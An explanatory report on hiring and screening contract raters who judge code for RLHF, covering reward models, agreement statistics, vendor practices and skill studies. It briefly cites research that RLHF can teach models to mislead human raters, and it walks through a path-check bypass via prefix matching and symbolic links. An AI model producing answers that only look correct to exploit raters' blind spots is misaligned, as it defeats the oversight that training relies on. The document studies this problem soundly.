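# Does Credentialed Expertise Among Contract Raters Improve Feedback on Code?

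## What do contract raters do with code, and what makes their feedback good?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, pay people to judge the models' output. Many of those who judge code are contract raters, software engineers who work by the task or the hour, usually through a data vendor such as Scale AI or Mercor. A company can pay more for raters with stronger credentials, meaning evidence of expertise that exists before the rating starts, such as a computer science degree or a senior job at a well-known employer. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on what happens to a rating after the rater submits it and on the ways a rating can be wrong.

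### How a rating reaches the model

Ratings shape a model through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form it has four steps.

1. The lab gives the model a request, such as a function to write, and samples two or more answers.
2. A rater compares the answers and marks one as better. Two answers to the same request, with the rater's choice between them, make a preference pair.
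3. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices. The reward model takes a request and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The lab trains the main model to write answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

The formula behind step 3 is short. For a request *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, with *r* for the reward model's number, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it as

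$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first answer's reward is 2 higher, the probability is about 88%.

In step 4 the main model writes its own answers, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, adds that training moves in small steps so the model stays close to its starting point. It also explains that a reward model is needed because the main model produces far more answers during training than a lab could pay people to read.

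The main model therefore learns from a reward model, which is a statistical copy of the raters' choices, rather than from the raters directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the true correctness of an answer, the rating a person gives it, and the reward used in training. Training increases the reward, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the raters' choices track correctness. The reward model picks up blind spots that many raters share as well as their knowledge. Good feedback on code therefore ranks working, secure code above code that only looks working and secure. Such feedback becomes harder to give as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's errors became subtler as it became more accurate, and its raters had more trouble spotting them.

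### What a rater sees and does

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the detailed instructions for one such job in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The NVIDIA dataset contains about 40,000 comparisons, 8,857 of them on code. Scale AI supplied the code raters.

A rater on this project reads a request, often with some earlier conversation, and two answers from different models. If the request is unusable, for instance because it contains someone's phone number, the rater flags it and stops. Otherwise the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, ticks boxes for particular faults, and writes 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. The rater then compares the answers on a scale that runs from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and gives a reason in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search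 engine but no AI tools. For code, the project also asks them to check whether the snippet has enough comments and follows an established coding style, but none of the five scales is about security.

That single task yields a preference pair, a set of scores and a short critique, which is a written review of what is wrong with an answer. Other projects pay for the critique alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers reviewed model-written Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per review. Contractors then graded critiques, four at a time, on seven-point scales that covered whether a critique pointed out a particular known bug, whether it missed anything severe, and whether it contained a nitpick or a problem that was not there.

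Raters also write rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or another model can later use to grade an answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who work for Mercor, describes a project in which workers spent several hours per task writing requests, ideal answers and then long lists of what made each answer ideal. The same feature notes that code is unusual because a machine can check whether it runs. Raters can therefore also give feedback by writing tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right one. The raters Wen and colleagues recruited to judge programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

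Raters now review larger pieces of code than they did in these studies. McAleese and colleagues used short snippets and no multi-file projects. A December 2026 listing on AITraining.jobs, *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, is for raters who check whole software changes made by coding agents and grade failures such as missed edge cases and weak tests.

Feedback on code also comes from sources other than contract raters. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on training coding agents, uses feedback from professional developers at their ordinary work. A language model reads each developer's reply to the assistant and labels it as satisfied or not. Some preference pairs need no rater. One of the datasets behind *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training reward models, pairs programs with copies to which the dataset's makers deliberately added bugs. The same training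 mix still includes the human choices from HelpSteer3.

### How to tell whether a rating is good

Suppose a rater reviews 100 programs, 40 of which each contain one bug that the researchers know about. The rater reports the bug in 24 of the 40, a detection rate of 60%. The rater also reports 6 problems that do not exist, so 6 of the 30 reports, or 20%, are false alarms. The rater accepts 12 of the 40 faulty programs as correct, a false approval rate of 30%.

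Detection and false approval do not add up to 100% here, because the rater rejected 4 faulty programs for the wrong reason. That hardly matters in a preference pair, since the faulty program still ranks lower, but it matters a good deal in a critique. The names can also mislead, because Wen and colleagues call a false approval a "false positive", while security engineers use that phrase for a false alarm, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

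Calculating any of the three figures requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so researchers use bugs that they or their contractors have deliberately inserted into the code. The alternative is to collect bugs that earlier raters caught, but McAleese and colleagues observe that these are easier to spot, because a person has already found each one.

When nobody knows the right answer, projects fall back on inter-rater agreement: how often do people who judge the same item say the same thing? Raw agreement flatters raters. Two people who each approve 90% of programs at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement *p*ₒ, subtracting the agreement *p*ₑ expected from chance, and dividing by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

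$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If those two people actually agree on 90% of programs, kappa is only 0.44. On graded scales, researchers use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Published kappas depend on how the ratings were filtered and what the raters were asked. Wang and colleagues report 0.897 for code, but each task went to three to five raters, and the project kept only the three ratings closest to each other and dropped tasks on which even those three lay far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, first-pass agreement was low, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706 only after similar filtering and the removal of raters whom the vendor had come to distrust. McAleese and colleagues found that the same contractors agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was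 comprehensive.

Agreement also doesn't measure whether the raters are right, since five people who all miss a security hole agree perfectly. Grading a reward model by how well it predicts human choices, as *BigCodeArena* (2025) does with 4,700 votes on code, has the same problem, because the model loses no points for missing flaws that the voters also missed.

A lab ultimately wants to know whether a model writes better code after training on one group's ratings than on another's. To find out, the lab has to run the whole process of rating and training at least twice. McAleese and colleagues call that too expensive and assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model.

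### Four things that "expertise" can mean

A company that advertises for expert coders could want any of four things, and the same person does not always have all four.

Credentials are the easiest to check. Wang and colleagues, for example, required work experience in software engineering for the code portion of their dataset. Years of experience are technically a credential too, but they deserve separate treatment because researchers can test whether accuracy rises with them. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years of Python experience.

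Demonstrated skill is accuracy on tasks whose right answer is known. Wen and colleagues hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students to judge programs, gave them warm-up examples, and used their error rate to verify their skill. These students had weaker credentials than a senior engineer. Vendors can measure demonstrated skill by mixing gold tasks, which have known answers, into a rater's ordinary work.

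Reviewing code also takes knowledge specific to the task, such as knowledge of the library, the codebase or the kind of vulnerability involved. This knowledge changes from one task to the next and seldom shows on a CV. McAleese and colleagues read through their contractors' reviews and concluded that people with solid Python experience sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular library.

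### The "/safedir" function

One small program shows how much can hang on that last kind of knowledge. The request comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, and McAleese and colleagues put it to ChatGPT. It asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". Without its comments and error messages, ChatGPT's answer comes down to this:

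```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full)
```

The function reads well. It tidies up the path, checks that the path begins with the permitted directory, and only then opens the file. A rater who tries a few inputs will see something like the first three rows below.

| Path requested | Path after tidying | Check | Where the file really is |
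|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | allowed | inside |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refused | outside |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | refused | outside |
| /safedir_other/file | /safedir_other/file | **allowed** | **outside** |
| /safedir/link, a link to /etc/passwd | /safedir/link | **allowed** | **outside** |

The third row is the well-known attack that uses ".." to mean "go up one directory". The function handles it, so a rater who tried it could reasonably feel reassured.

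The fourth row gets through because `startswith` compares characters rather than directories, and "/safedir_other" begins with "/safedir". Anyone who can name a neighbouring directory that begins with the same characters can therefore read its contents.

The fifth row involves a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location. `abspath` only rearranges the text of a path, without reading the disk. The documentation for Python's *os.path* describes another function, `realpath`, which follows such links to their destination. ChatGPT's answer doesn't use `realpath`, so the link's harmless name passes the check and `open` then follows the link out of the directory. The attack requires a link inside "/safedir" that already exists or that the attacker can create.

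CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, identified both holes. It recommended `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names, "or a more robust method". In ChatGPT's code, `commonpath` would block access to the neighbouring directory but not access through the link, because it also compares only the text of the paths. The code has to resolve the path with `realpath` first. The critique also raised lesser issues, such as the function opening files only for reading, which McAleese and colleagues say it overstated. So a contractor grading this critique would need nearly the same knowledge as one writing it.

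That knowledge is narrow. The rater has to know that comparing the characters of two paths doesn't show that a file is inside a directory, that `abspath` doesn't resolve symbolic links, and that a hostile user will try to exploit both. An engineer could work in data analysis for ten years without needing any of this, while a student who has just taken a security course might see the problem at once. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 47 people, most of them students, wrote this function. Those who got it right usually either already knew how to resolve a path to its true location or found out by searching the web. On that study's grading scale, ChatGPT's version would count as "partially secure", since it stops ".." but not symbolic links.

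Professionals make the same mistake in software they ship. Beber's *EscapeRoute* reported both flaws in a server that Anthropic published to let AI applications work with files inside approved directories. The server checked paths with `startsWith`. It also resolved symbolic links and rejected bad ones, but its error handler caught the rejection, checked only the directory containing the link, and let the request through. A reviewer who looked for link-handling code would have found it, even though it was flawed. Anthropic released a fix in July 2025, and the vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), rates the link flaw 7.3, or "high".

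Suppose a preference pair contains ChatGPT's function and a longer version that uses `realpath` and `commonpath`. A rater who misses the security holes in ChatGPT's function sees two correct answers. Wang and colleagues instructed their raters to slightly prefer the shorter answer when two seem tied, so this rater would follow the instructions by voting for the insecure code.

If one rater in five notices the security flaw and the other four pick the shorter answer, the insecure version wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model's formula fits that result by scoring the insecure version about 1.4 higher. Filtering for agreement can make this worse. If four raters mildly prefer the short answer and one strongly prefers the safe one, a rule that keeps the three closest ratings discards the only rating from someone who saw the problem. The reward model has no separate record of which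 answer was safe, so it learns whatever features of the text distinguish the winners, here perhaps brevity and a tidy `startswith`. It then rewards those features in answers to requests that no rater has seen.

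## How do labs and vendors recruit, test and rank coding raters?

The vote on the "/safedir" function is wrong because four of the five raters lack one narrow piece of knowledge. A lab that wants more raters like the fifth usually relies on a data vendor to find them. The vendor advertises for engineers, screens them, assigns them to projects and checks their work. Most public information about this process comes from the vendors, who have a commercial reason to make their raters sound expert.

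### From cheap labelling to specialists

Vendors did not always look for engineers. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes an earlier online gig economy of rote jobs, such as labelling data and screening content, and reports that "white-collar" work gained ground throughout 2026.

Labs wanted programmers because AI developers came to believe that a model that codes better also gives better answers on subjects unrelated to software, according to The Information's *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race*. OpenAI had used engineers from Turing, a company that sells access to part-time programmers, for more than a year when Google managers approached Turing too. The managers asked whether they would need 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers to improve the code from Google's models, and how soon the programmers could start. This account comes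 from a person who heard the discussion, so it is better evidence of demand than a vendor's advertising.

The usual explanation for the shift is that models became too capable for the people who used to label their data. Kim argues in *Mercor*, a February 2026 profile of the company for investors, that labs need thousands of experts to judge answers and write preference data. Recruiting firms take months to find such people, while bulk labelling companies such as Appen offer volume without expertise. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), similarly writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because professional work depends on knowing how people do a task and how a specific company wants it done.

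The argument fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's errors became subtler as the model improved. But that observation shows only that the raters' job became harder, not that people with stronger credentials do it better. A company that sells access to experts would probably make the argument either way.

Vendors' figures for the size of the expert workforce also need careful reading. Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from August, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, less than 1% of five million. By the company's account, they share a little over $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $70 an hour, the lowest rate in Mercor's *Software Engineering Expert* listing, that is roughly two hours' work. Most of the five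 million have presumably signed up but are not working on a given day.

### From application to paid work

Mercor publishes its application process in unusual detail. It uses its software engineering listing to build a pool of engineers, not to fill a particular job. When a lab's project needs a certain programming language or specialty, Mercor invites matching people from the pool to apply for that project. An invitation can take from a week to several months to arrive. Mercor also recruits through its members, who earn 20% of what the people they refer are paid, up to a limit.

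An engineer applying to Mercor starts by uploading a résumé. Mercor asks for professional experience in building and shipping software, and tells applicants that where they trained matters less than whether they have been responsible for code in production. A job history is also a credential, so Mercor has changed which credential it prefers rather than stopped using them. Its application guide says that it first screens candidates who use LinkedIn's quick application form on their profile and résumé alone. Some roles also require a minimum number of years of experience.

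The next step is an interview with an AI system. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, the system asks role-specific questions on camera for about 20 minutes, then transcribes and evaluates the answers. Some interviews include a whiteboard or require the candidate to share a screen, and technical interviews can cover past work in depth. A candidate can retake the interview up to three times. Only the latest attempt counts, but hiring managers can see the number of retakes.

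An interview like this tests knowledge more directly than a résumé does, but it doesn't show whether the candidate can find bugs. Someone can talk sensibly about file paths and still overlook a bad path check in a page of code.

Mercor sets written and practical tests that it says mirror real projects, although it calls the interview its only screening method. A pass counts towards every role that uses the same test, and can get an engineer considered for work without a separate application. Most tests allow one attempt, and Mercor doesn't tell candidates their scores. Candidates may not use AI tools unless Mercor explicitly allows them. The tests include multiple-choice quizzes, which measure demonstrated skill against known answers, and written responses, which depend partly on the reviewer's judgment if a human reviews them.

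A work trial is the closest thing to a direct test of the job. Under the terms in Mercor's *Work Trial*, a candidate spends four to six hours on a task like those in the project. Mercor pays for the trial whether or not an offer follows, provided the work is complete and the candidate made a real effort. The project lead then reviews the submission and decides whether to make an offer. A trial tests the right kind of work, but the result is one person's opinion of a few hours of it. The lead could easily pass a candidate who overlooks an issue the lead has never considered either, such as symbolic links.

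During onboarding, the engineer also has to verify their identity. Mercor's *Complete ID Verification* requires a government-issued document and a short selfie video, and refers to a separate background check on employment and education history. However, Mercor's background-check page lists checks for criminal records, civil lawsuits, professional discipline, sanctions and watchlists, but not past employers or degrees. Mercor may revoke a contract if the engineer fails the background check. It is unclear whether anyone confirms that the engineer worked at the companies listed on their résumé, although a lab that pays extra for a senior job title is relying on that work history.

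Snorkel AI, another vendor, is a little more explicit. In *Get paid to put your coding expertise to work on frontier AI*, it promises to confirm an engineer's identity and credentials through a background check before they can browse projects, but it doesn't explain what the credential check involves.

Training is usually the last step, but it sometimes comes earlier. Mercor's course, Rubric Academy, is unpaid for applicants and paid when it is part of a work trial or contract. Each project also has written guidelines, which Mercor says are meant to "ensure consistency across raters". Guidelines can make raters agree more often without making them more accurate. NVIDIA's rule of preferring the shorter of two tied answers, for example, could have this effect.

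### Gold tasks, reviewers and removal

Once the engineer is working, a vendor can keep measuring demonstrated skill with gold tasks, provided the rater can't tell which tasks are tests. Mercor's glossary defines quality assurance as a process for keeping work accurate, consistent and complete, but has no entry for gold tasks, and Snorkel's page for coders doesn't mention them. This is at most weak evidence that the companies don't use them, since publicising gold tasks would encourage raters to look out for them.

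Gold tasks suit short jobs better than long ones. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%. After 20 gold tasks each, the weaker rater will tie with or beat the stronger one about 29% of the time. If each task takes five minutes, the vendor can add more tasks until the difference is clear. If each task takes an hour and pays $280, as on the Snorkel project for Anthropic, the first 20 would cost $5,600 per rater and take half a working week.

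This may be one reason vendors of longer tasks have other raters review submissions. Snorkel pays experts to check each other's work for correctness, rigour and clarity, and to improve it where necessary. At Mercor, contractors both create and review tasks in a tool named RL Studio, according to Mercor's index of help pages. The company also collects endorsements from teammates in weekly surveys. Reviewers can catch careless work and ignored instructions with fairly little effort, but they catch a subtle bug only if they know something the first rater didn't. Endorsements may reflect how pleasant or responsive teammates are as much as how accurate their work is.

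Raters who do well get easier access to further work. Mercor's "instant offers" let hiring managers skip some of the usual steps for people whose earlier interviews and assessments fit a new project. Raters who do badly can lose their place. Mercor lists performance problems and policy violations among the reasons for removing someone from a project, and the removal of distrusted raters from HelpSteer2 is some evidence from a customer that such removals happen.

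### What different vendors ask for and pay

DataAnnotation takes the clearest position against hiring on credentials. The company writes in *Which Freelance Platforms Pay Software Developers Top Rates?* that "we don't really care where you have worked" and that the quality of a person's work decides how far they progress. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants for coding projects need to be proficient in at least one programming language and should set aside an hour for the entry test. Those who pass get access to paid projects, and specialised tests lead to harder ones. A freelance writer with two years on the platform describes a similar system in The Work at Home Woman's *DataAnnotation Tech Review*, with a dashboard that lists qualification tests separately from projects.

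If DataAnnotation works as advertised, it ranks people mostly by demonstrated skill. But somebody has to judge the "quality" of completed work, and the company doesn't explain in its advertising how it does this. If it compares raters with one another, an engineer could be ranked lower for being the only rater to spot a flaw.

Outlier, which Scale AI owns and operates, emphasizes degrees when recruiting. Its *Become the expert that AI learns from* invites applicants to join more than 900,000 "MAs, PhDs, and college graduates", by Outlier's count. On its page for coders, Snorkel puts professional experience ahead of any specific degree. It limits the work to contractors in the United States, excluding California residents.

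At least one vendor has recruited junior engineers. In a notice to job seekers at Lafayette College, AfterQuery sought software engineers with one to three years of professional experience for debugging, code review and similar tasks.

The work varies, as do the requirements. Mercor's engineers may turn a system they once built into a problem for a model to solve, or flag code that would pass review but fail under heavy use. Snorkel has its experts design command-line problems, with automatic checks on the solution, that a strong engineer can solve but today's coding agents often can't. DataAnnotation's *Get paid to code remotely on a schedule you choose* lists rating answers and building tests and rubrics. An engineer who is good at one of these jobs isn't necessarily good at the others, because writing a hard problem takes inventiveness and rating a stranger's code takes patience and suspicion.

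Vendors advertise pay on their own pages, such as Outlier's *Coding Expertise Sought for AI Training*. AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks vendors, also lists advertised pay in *AI Training Coding Jobs* and earns a commission on some sign-ups. Raters don't necessarily take home the advertised rates.

| Vendor | Advertised pay for coding | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $70–$150 an hour | Varies with the scope and depth of the project |
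| Snorkel AI | A fixed sum per task | Varies with the task's complexity and the person's experience |
| DataAnnotation | From $40 an hour | In its own 2026 posts, DataAnnotation puts coders at $50–$100 or more |
| Outlier | $16.25 an hour on average | Worldwide listing from April 2026, with incentives on top |
| AfterQuery, via AITraining.jobs | $50 or $75 an hour | $50 for a "College Software Engineering Expert", $75 for a "Software Developer Expert" |

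Outlier's figure covers raters in many countries, which may explain why it is so much lower than the others. In September 2025 Outlier advertised coding work at up to $50 an hour. According to a 2024 job notice from Scale AI, "Tier 3" coding experts in the United States averaged $50 an hour on core projects. People with PhDs could get more, and anyone could get less during onboarding. Pay also depended on a skills assessment, location and how badly a project needed people, so the tier reflected more than credentials and demonstrated skill.

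Pay at Turing and Surge AI is harder to compare. AITraining.jobs lists a Turing role for a Python and JavaScript developer but gives no hourly rate. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives a median of $180 an hour for finance and accounting roles at Surge, which is a poor guide to what Surge pays programmers.

The whole board listed 350 open coding roles on December 5, 2026, typically at $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. Pay varies widely by vendor. The rate card's median for software and IT roles is $30 an hour at Rise Data Labs and $110 at IXO, a company that also recruits for AI training. Some of that gap probably comes from where each company hires, so a lab can't assume that raters' credentials, let alone their skill, rise in proportion to their pay.

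AfterQuery's two listings are better evidence of how much credentials affect pay, because the same vendor advertises both. The developer role pays 50% more than the college role. However, the projects may also differ in difficulty, so credentials may not explain the whole gap.

### Project Marlin

The coding project with the fullest outside account is Marlin, Snorkel's internal name for its work on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Business Insider published the first report by early June 2026, after speaking to two contractors and reading Snorkel's guidelines for the project. dev.ua's *The “Invisible Army” of Developers* and Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026) both retell that report, so they don't independently confirm it.

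About 1,000 software engineers took part, all with experience in software development. A task went roughly as follows.

1. The engineer chose a code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, from a list of thousands.
2. The engineer prepared a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and wrote a prompt explaining what the model should do.
3. Two models each produced a version of the change. The engineer didn't know which versions of the models they were.
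4. The engineer compared the two results, picked the better one and judged whether the model had worked at the level of detail the prompt asked for.
5. The engineer also sent follow-up prompts, to see how the models handled the context of the conversation.
6. Snorkel's reviewers checked the submission, sometimes over several rounds with the engineer.

The output is a preference pair, like those in HelpSteer3, but the engineer does much more work to produce it. Engineers choose the repository and write the prompt, so they can work on code they understand, which could partly solve the problem of matching raters to tasks. Hiding the models' identities stops engineers from favouring whichever one they think is newer.

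The two contractors said they earned $280 per task and that a task usually took about an hour. Huxiu's headline gives $280 as an hourly wage, which leaves out time spent answering reviewers. A task that took two hours in all would pay $140 an hour, which is within Mercor's advertised range. According to dev.ua, Snorkel says on its website that its top experts earn more than $3,000 a week, the pay for about eleven tasks at $280 each.

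If each of the 1,000 engineers completed ten tasks, their pay would cost the lab $2.8 million, before any reviewers' wages or Snorkel's fee. That would buy 10,000 comparisons, only slightly more than HelpSteer3 has on code, although NVIDIA had several raters judge each HelpSteer3 comparison.

The contractors understood the aim as teaching Claude Code to write simpler code that is easier to maintain. In one task, an engineer asked for a reorganisation of how a system stores and processes "execution metadata", the records of how its processes run. The new code was supposed to be clearer without changing what the product did. Automatic tests can check fairly well whether the product still behaves the same way, but whether the code is clearer is a matter of judgement, and long experience of maintaining other people's code seems likely to help.

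In another task, the engineer requested a security fix to the way MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning models, loads Python packages along with some models. The fix had to block command injection, in which an attacker hides an extra command in text that a program will run, while still allowing every approved option of pip, Python's package installer. The instructions listed security as a criterion alongside correctness, reliability and maintainability, which at least prompts the engineer to look for a vulnerability. To judge whether the fix removes it, the engineer also has to know which pip options an attacker could abuse.

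## Do credentials and entry tests identify people who judge code well?

Screening raters is a form of prediction. AfterQuery pays "developer" experts more than "college" ones, which makes sense if the developers will judge code more accurately. Researchers can test a prediction like this by recording raters' credentials, measuring their accuracy on later tasks, and calculating how strongly the two are correlated.

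The usual measure of how well a credential predicts accuracy is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the credential has no straight-line relationship with accuracy. The same relationship can be expressed as a hit rate, which is how often the person with the stronger credential in a randomly chosen pair is also the more accurate. Guessing would give 50%. If credentials and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 gives a hit rate of about 60%, and 0.5 gives about 67%.

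### What a senior title predicts

The closest test of pay tiers is *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019). Its participants were 104 professional Java developers from two software companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Both companies graded their developers as junior, intermediate or senior and paid about 20% more at each step, so a senior earned about 44% more than a junior.

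Each developer completed five small tasks, such as adding a function to a cash machine program, writing tests, or fixing a bug in a medical laboratory's ordering system. An online tool combined the results into a skill score that accounted for each task's difficulty.

| What the researchers knew beforehand | Correlation with measured skill | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company grade (junior, intermediate, senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
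| Years as a professional developer | 0.28 | 60% |
| Years of Java programming | 0.31 | 62% |
| Developer's rating of their own programming skill | 0.29 | 65% |
| Developer's confidence about how to solve the study's tasks | 0.37 | 64% |

The company grade, the only one of these that set anyone's pay, was the weakest predictor. In skill, 26% of seniors scored in the lowest quarter, almost the same as the 29% of juniors. The grade was better at predicting who would score in the highest quarter, which 29% of seniors but only 7% of juniors reached. On the hardest task, the laboratory bug, 20% of seniors, 19% of intermediates and 4% of juniors succeeded. A client who cared about that task would have had good reason to pay more for an intermediate developer than for a junior, but almost no reason to pay more still for a senior.

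Titles also meant different things at the two companies. The typical junior at one scored higher than the typical intermediate at the other. A data vendor sees titles from hundreds of employers, so its titles are probably even less consistent. But titles predicted scores little better within each company, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.12. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have based titles on seniority or the ability to work unsupervised, rather than programming skill.

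The developers' self-ratings did relatively well, but nobody's pay depended on them. If a vendor hired people based on self-ratings, many applicants would soon inflate theirs.

### Years, degrees and knowledge of the project

*Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* (Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, 2017) studied 126 programmers at four companies in Finland and Estonia and three universities in Spain and Ecuador. Participants had two hours to write a program that either scored a bowling game or steered an imaginary Mars rover. The researchers then ran a fixed set of tests on the parts each person had attempted.

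Years of programming in industry had a correlation of only 0.108 with quality, which could easily be due to chance. Other credentials were more strongly related to quality. In an analysis of the 115 people with complete data, which adjusted for a dozen factors, a computer science degree was associated with 18.8 more points of quality on a scale of 0 to 100. That estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 37 points. Each year of programming at university was associated with another 3.6 points. Everyday use of the code editor in the experiment was associated with 18.5 points, about as much as the degree.

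Dieste and colleagues suggest that university assignments are graded and get steadily harder, while much professional programming is routine. If they are right, a programmer with ten years in a job can be little better at the skills in this test than one with a single year.

Other research is mixed on whether experienced developers write better code, partly because researchers define experience differently. *Evaluating the Impact of Developer Experience on Code Quality* (Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo) reviewed 18 studies. Only three measured career experience, such as years in industry. Two of those linked it to better code, and the third, by Dieste and colleagues, found no link. The other 15 measured experience of a specific project, such as time spent on it or number of changes made. Eight of them linked more experience to better code, three to worse code, and four were inconclusive.

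The studies disagree less when they are grouped by how they measured quality. Among the project studies that counted confirmed bugs, six favoured experience, three were inconclusive and none went against it. All three results against experience came from studies of "technical debt", which is code that works but will take extra effort later. Even the bug counts need careful interpretation, because teams may give their most experienced members the riskiest changes.

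Familiarity with a particular codebase is the kind of experience with the strongest evidence behind it. Letting engineers choose their own repository, as on Project Marlin, may therefore improve accuracy more than requiring more years of experience.

The same three researchers later studied a group more like contract raters. For *Aged to Perfection?* (2025), they collected 401 code repositories from 98 freelancers who advertised on the platform Workana, and scanned them with SonarQube, an automatic code checker. Freelancers with under three years of experience in a language averaged 45.0 issues per 1,000 lines, those with three to five years averaged 56.6, and those with more than five averaged 28.4. However, freelancers varied so much that differences this large could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Most of the issues made code hard to maintain rather than likely to fail, and the average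 for issues likely to cause failures rose slightly with experience.

### How a minimum requirement hides the value of experience

A weak correlation among people who have already passed a screen doesn't prove that the screen is useless. Suppose twelve programmers apply to a vendor, two at each level of experience. Each year of experience adds an average of three percentage points to a programmer's detection rate, but the two programmers at each level differ by 30 points for other reasons.

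| Years of experience | Detection rate, first programmer | Detection rate, second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 21% | 51% |
| 4 | 27% | 57% |
| 6 | 33% | 63% |
| 8 | 39% | 69% |
| 10 | 45% | 75% |

Among all twelve people, the correlation between experience and detection is 0.56. If the vendor admits only the four with at least eight years of experience, each year still adds three points, but the correlation among those four is only 0.20. The correlation falls because of range restriction: experience now varies by just two years, while the other differences between people are as large as before.

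If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of experience inside the pool divided by its spread among all applicants, the correlation inside the pool is

$$r_{\text{pool}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

In the example *u* is about 0.29, and the formula gives 0.20.

The minimum experience requirement helped here. It raised the average detection rate from 45% to 57%, although it turned away someone who catches 63% of bugs and admitted someone who catches 39%. If you studied only the four admitted raters, you could easily conclude that experience hardly matters. That would be roughly right when choosing among people who already have eight years of experience, because paying extra for ten adds little compared with finding out who is good.

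Dieste and colleagues provide some evidence on how much experience to require. Among people who worked from the less detailed of two kinds of instructions, those with under 0.6 years in industry averaged 19% for quality, and everyone else averaged 56%. The low group had only 17 people, and the researchers used software to choose the cut-off from the results, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But if most of the benefit arrives in the first year, a ten-year requirement mainly reduces the supply of raters.

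The developers in the study by Jørgensen and colleagues had 0.7 to 27 years of experience, so range restriction probably explains little of the study's weak result for experience. Hiring could still have affected that result if the two companies took only unusually promising beginners. Those beginners would be better than typical ones, and experience would look less valuable than it is among people who apply to a vendor.

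### Tests that catch people who cannot program

An entry test can measure skill without using years of experience or job titles as a substitute. Its simplest use is to exclude people who can't program at all. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) explain in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that researchers need such a test because studies of programmers pay much better than studies of ordinary computer users, which gives people with no programming skill a reason to sign up. Rating work creates the same incentive, with more money at stake.

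In 2021, Danilova and her co-authors tested 16 screening questions on 249 people, including programmers and non-programmers, and also tried the questions under adversarial conditions. They recommended six. The most reliable questions took the longest to answer, so the team later added time limits to make screening quicker. Passing shows that someone has some programming skill, but not that they could find a subtle bug.

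That research predates ChatGPT. An applicant can now paste a basic programming question into a chatbot and get an answer within seconds, so a time limit that makes a web search impractical offers much less protection. Someone who passed the test this way may also use a chatbot to rate code, and the lab then pays an engineer's wage for ratings produced by a model. NVIDIA's project banned its raters from using AI tools, but a ban is hard to enforce on people who work at home.

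### AI-led interviews compared with résumés

Interviews are harder to fake than short questions, and AI makes them cheap enough to give to every applicant. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments on AI interviews for junior technical jobs, using the platform of micro1, the recruitment company that built the interviewer. Two of the four authors work at micro1, which benefits commercially from a good result. The paper's opening acknowledgements name no funder.

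The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, adapts its questions to the answers and includes a short coding task. The system rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives the session a proctoring score.

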